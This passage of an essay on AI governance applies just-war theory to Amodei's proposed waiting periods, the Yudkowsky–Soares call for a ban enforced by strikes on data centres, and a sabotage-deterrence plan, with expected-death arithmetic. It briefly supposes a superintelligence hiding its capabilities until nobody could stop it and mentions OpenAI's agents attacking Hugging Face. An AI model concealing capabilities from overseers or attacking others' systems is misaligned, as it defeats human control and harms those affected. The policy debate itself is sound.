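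By the end of November, Amodei had proposed five principles for legislation in his second essay, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help to build its successors. His proposal would also let regulators block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he did not suggest values for them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already has its own waiting period of only 14 days. The company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

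The six-week delay suggests that a company can slow down alone, at least briefly. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would use up about half of it. With that lead, a company could delay once by six weeks and stay in first place, but it would lose first place if it paused for a year. A visible delay may also make competitors more willing to believe that Anthropic would hold back if they did, which would raise q in the earlier calculation. But six weeks is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in a longer pause.

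Critics attacked Amodei's plan from both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that it would trust officials with a kill switch and let the largest companies write rules that keep others out, Freedom Bunker reports. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would instead ban superintelligent AI permanently.

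thezvi asks Amodei a useful question, which is whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei gives three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. Only the concern about authoritarian states depends on rivals. If he would still reject a universal pause, he is really defending AI on the ground that its benefits outweigh its risks, and he needs to show that this would be true even if nobody else were building it.

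### Stopping a rival by force

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They want an international ban on developing it, with monitoring of advanced chips and restrictions on research into more efficient methods. If a country went ahead and ignored warnings, they think other countries should be prepared to destroy its data centre, even if that country had nuclear weapons. Just-war theory provides several tests for such an attack.

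One question is whether there is a just cause before anybody has been attacked. In 1837 British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still treat this exchange as a source of the rules on self-defence, although McMahan thinks it concerned necessity more than proportionality. Michael Walzer's looser test would allow a state to strike first if an enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger.

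A country building superintelligence to cure diseases or make money does not intend to injure anyone, so attacking it fails even Walzer's test. Defenders of the ban can reply that endangering people is wrong, as well as attacking them. The man playing Russian roulette may be liable to lethal force even if he hopes the chamber is empty. But everyone can see the gun, whereas informed people disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe by a factor of about 200. At most, those responsible for the project would be liable. Killing cleaners in the data centre, or people who live nearby, would need a lesser-evil justification.

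The requirement of imminence is also hard to apply. A superintelligence might conceal what it could do until nobody could stop it, so a government that waited for an obvious threat might wait too long. If a particular training run were the last opportunity to intervene, a strike could satisfy the purpose of the requirement, because waiting would leave no time to try other means. But a government can describe almost any moment as the last opportunity, and researchers have no agreed test for identifying the real one.

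The attack also needs a reasonable chance of success. Destroying one data centre may only delay a country that still has its scientists and could rebuild underground. Supporters of a ban point out that only a few factories make the most advanced chips and that the largest data centres use enormous amounts of electricity, so both are hard to hide. But as methods improve, a smaller and less visible data centre may be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict research for this reason, but research is much harder to police than data centres.

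Then there is the risk of a war between great powers. McMahan thinks wars that are likely to turn nuclear are likely to be disproportionate, even when they are necessary for an important cause. Preventing extinction would be a more important cause than any he discusses, so the answer depends on the figures. Suppose a strike has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills two billion people, which means 40 million expected deaths. Let p be the chance that the project would otherwise kill all eight billion people, and s the chance that the strike prevents this permanently. With a margin of k, the strike is proportionate only if

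8 billion × p × s > k × 40 million, or p × s > 0.005k

The tenfold margin requires p × s to exceed 5%. Suppose the strike has a one-in-ten chance of working:

- If p is 95%, close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, p × s is 9.5% and the strike is proportionate.
- If p is 10%, p × s is 1%. The strike is disproportionate with the tenfold margin, though it would still save more lives than it cost on average.
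- If the chance of nuclear war were 20% instead of 2%, p × s would have to exceed 50%, and no strike with a one-in-ten chance of working could pass.

The tenfold margin may be too strict here, because the people whom a nuclear war would kill are also in danger from the AI. An impersonal view also favours the strike, since humanity would be more likely to recover from a nuclear war than from extinction. But an attack could make other governments build superintelligence faster and in secret, in which case s might be zero or negative. The case for bombing therefore depends on being confident both that the AI is dangerous and that bombing would reduce the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares give much more reason to be confident of the first than of the second.

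The ban is easier to defend than the bombing. Countries that signed a treaty would have agreed to inspections and penalties, though a country that refused to sign would not, and the signatories could try sanctions and chip controls before bombing. Even a peaceful ban would delay any cures that superintelligence could bring, and a permanent one would deny them to everyone. Proportionality therefore favours a ban that ends when developers can show that the danger is small, unless it is impossible to show this.

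### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that countries deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. Rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to cyberattacks against data centres or their power supply, and attack them physically as a last resort. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think the great powers are already in roughly this position. They suggest making the order of escalation clear and building data centres far from cities.

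This plan fits the necessity requirement well because it starts with the least harmful methods. It also avoids most of Kavka's paradox about nuclear deterrence. Disabling a remote data centre might kill nobody, so a country could threaten to do it without intending a massacre.

Just cause is harder to establish, because the threat is meant to prevent a rival from gaining dominance as well as to prevent anyone from losing control of an AI. Most just-war theorists deny that a country may attack merely because another is becoming more powerful, since that would let any country that was falling behind attack the leader. Hendrycks and his colleagues reply that a country with superintelligence might be able to leave its rivals defenceless by disabling their nuclear weapons. That would be much more serious than an ordinary loss of influence. But the leader may have no such plan, and its rivals would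 have to guess whether it did.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. Under this plan, a country has to act before its rival succeeds, using intelligence about a project whose progress is hard to see from outside. Hendrycks and his colleagues would reduce the chance of mistakes through agreed red lines and inspections. Critics doubt that anyone can draw the lines clearly when an important advance might come from a better algorithm, without any visible construction. If a group of AI agents attacked a country's data centre, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, that country's government might not know whether a rival had ordered the attack or had lost control of its software.

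Even small risks of escalation would add up. If rivals had a 5% chance each year of physically attacking a data centre, and one such attack in ten led to nuclear war, the annual risk of war would be 0.5%. Over 20 years it would reach about 10%. If such a war killed two billion people, the expected toll would be about 190 million deaths. The plan would have to lower the risk of extinction from AI by about 2.4 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as it caused, and by about 24 points to satisfy the tenfold margin.

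Better communication could reduce the risk of war without threats. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his second essay. A government whose data centre had just failed could use the hotline to ask what had happened before it retaliated, though a hotline cannot stop a country determined to build superintelligence.
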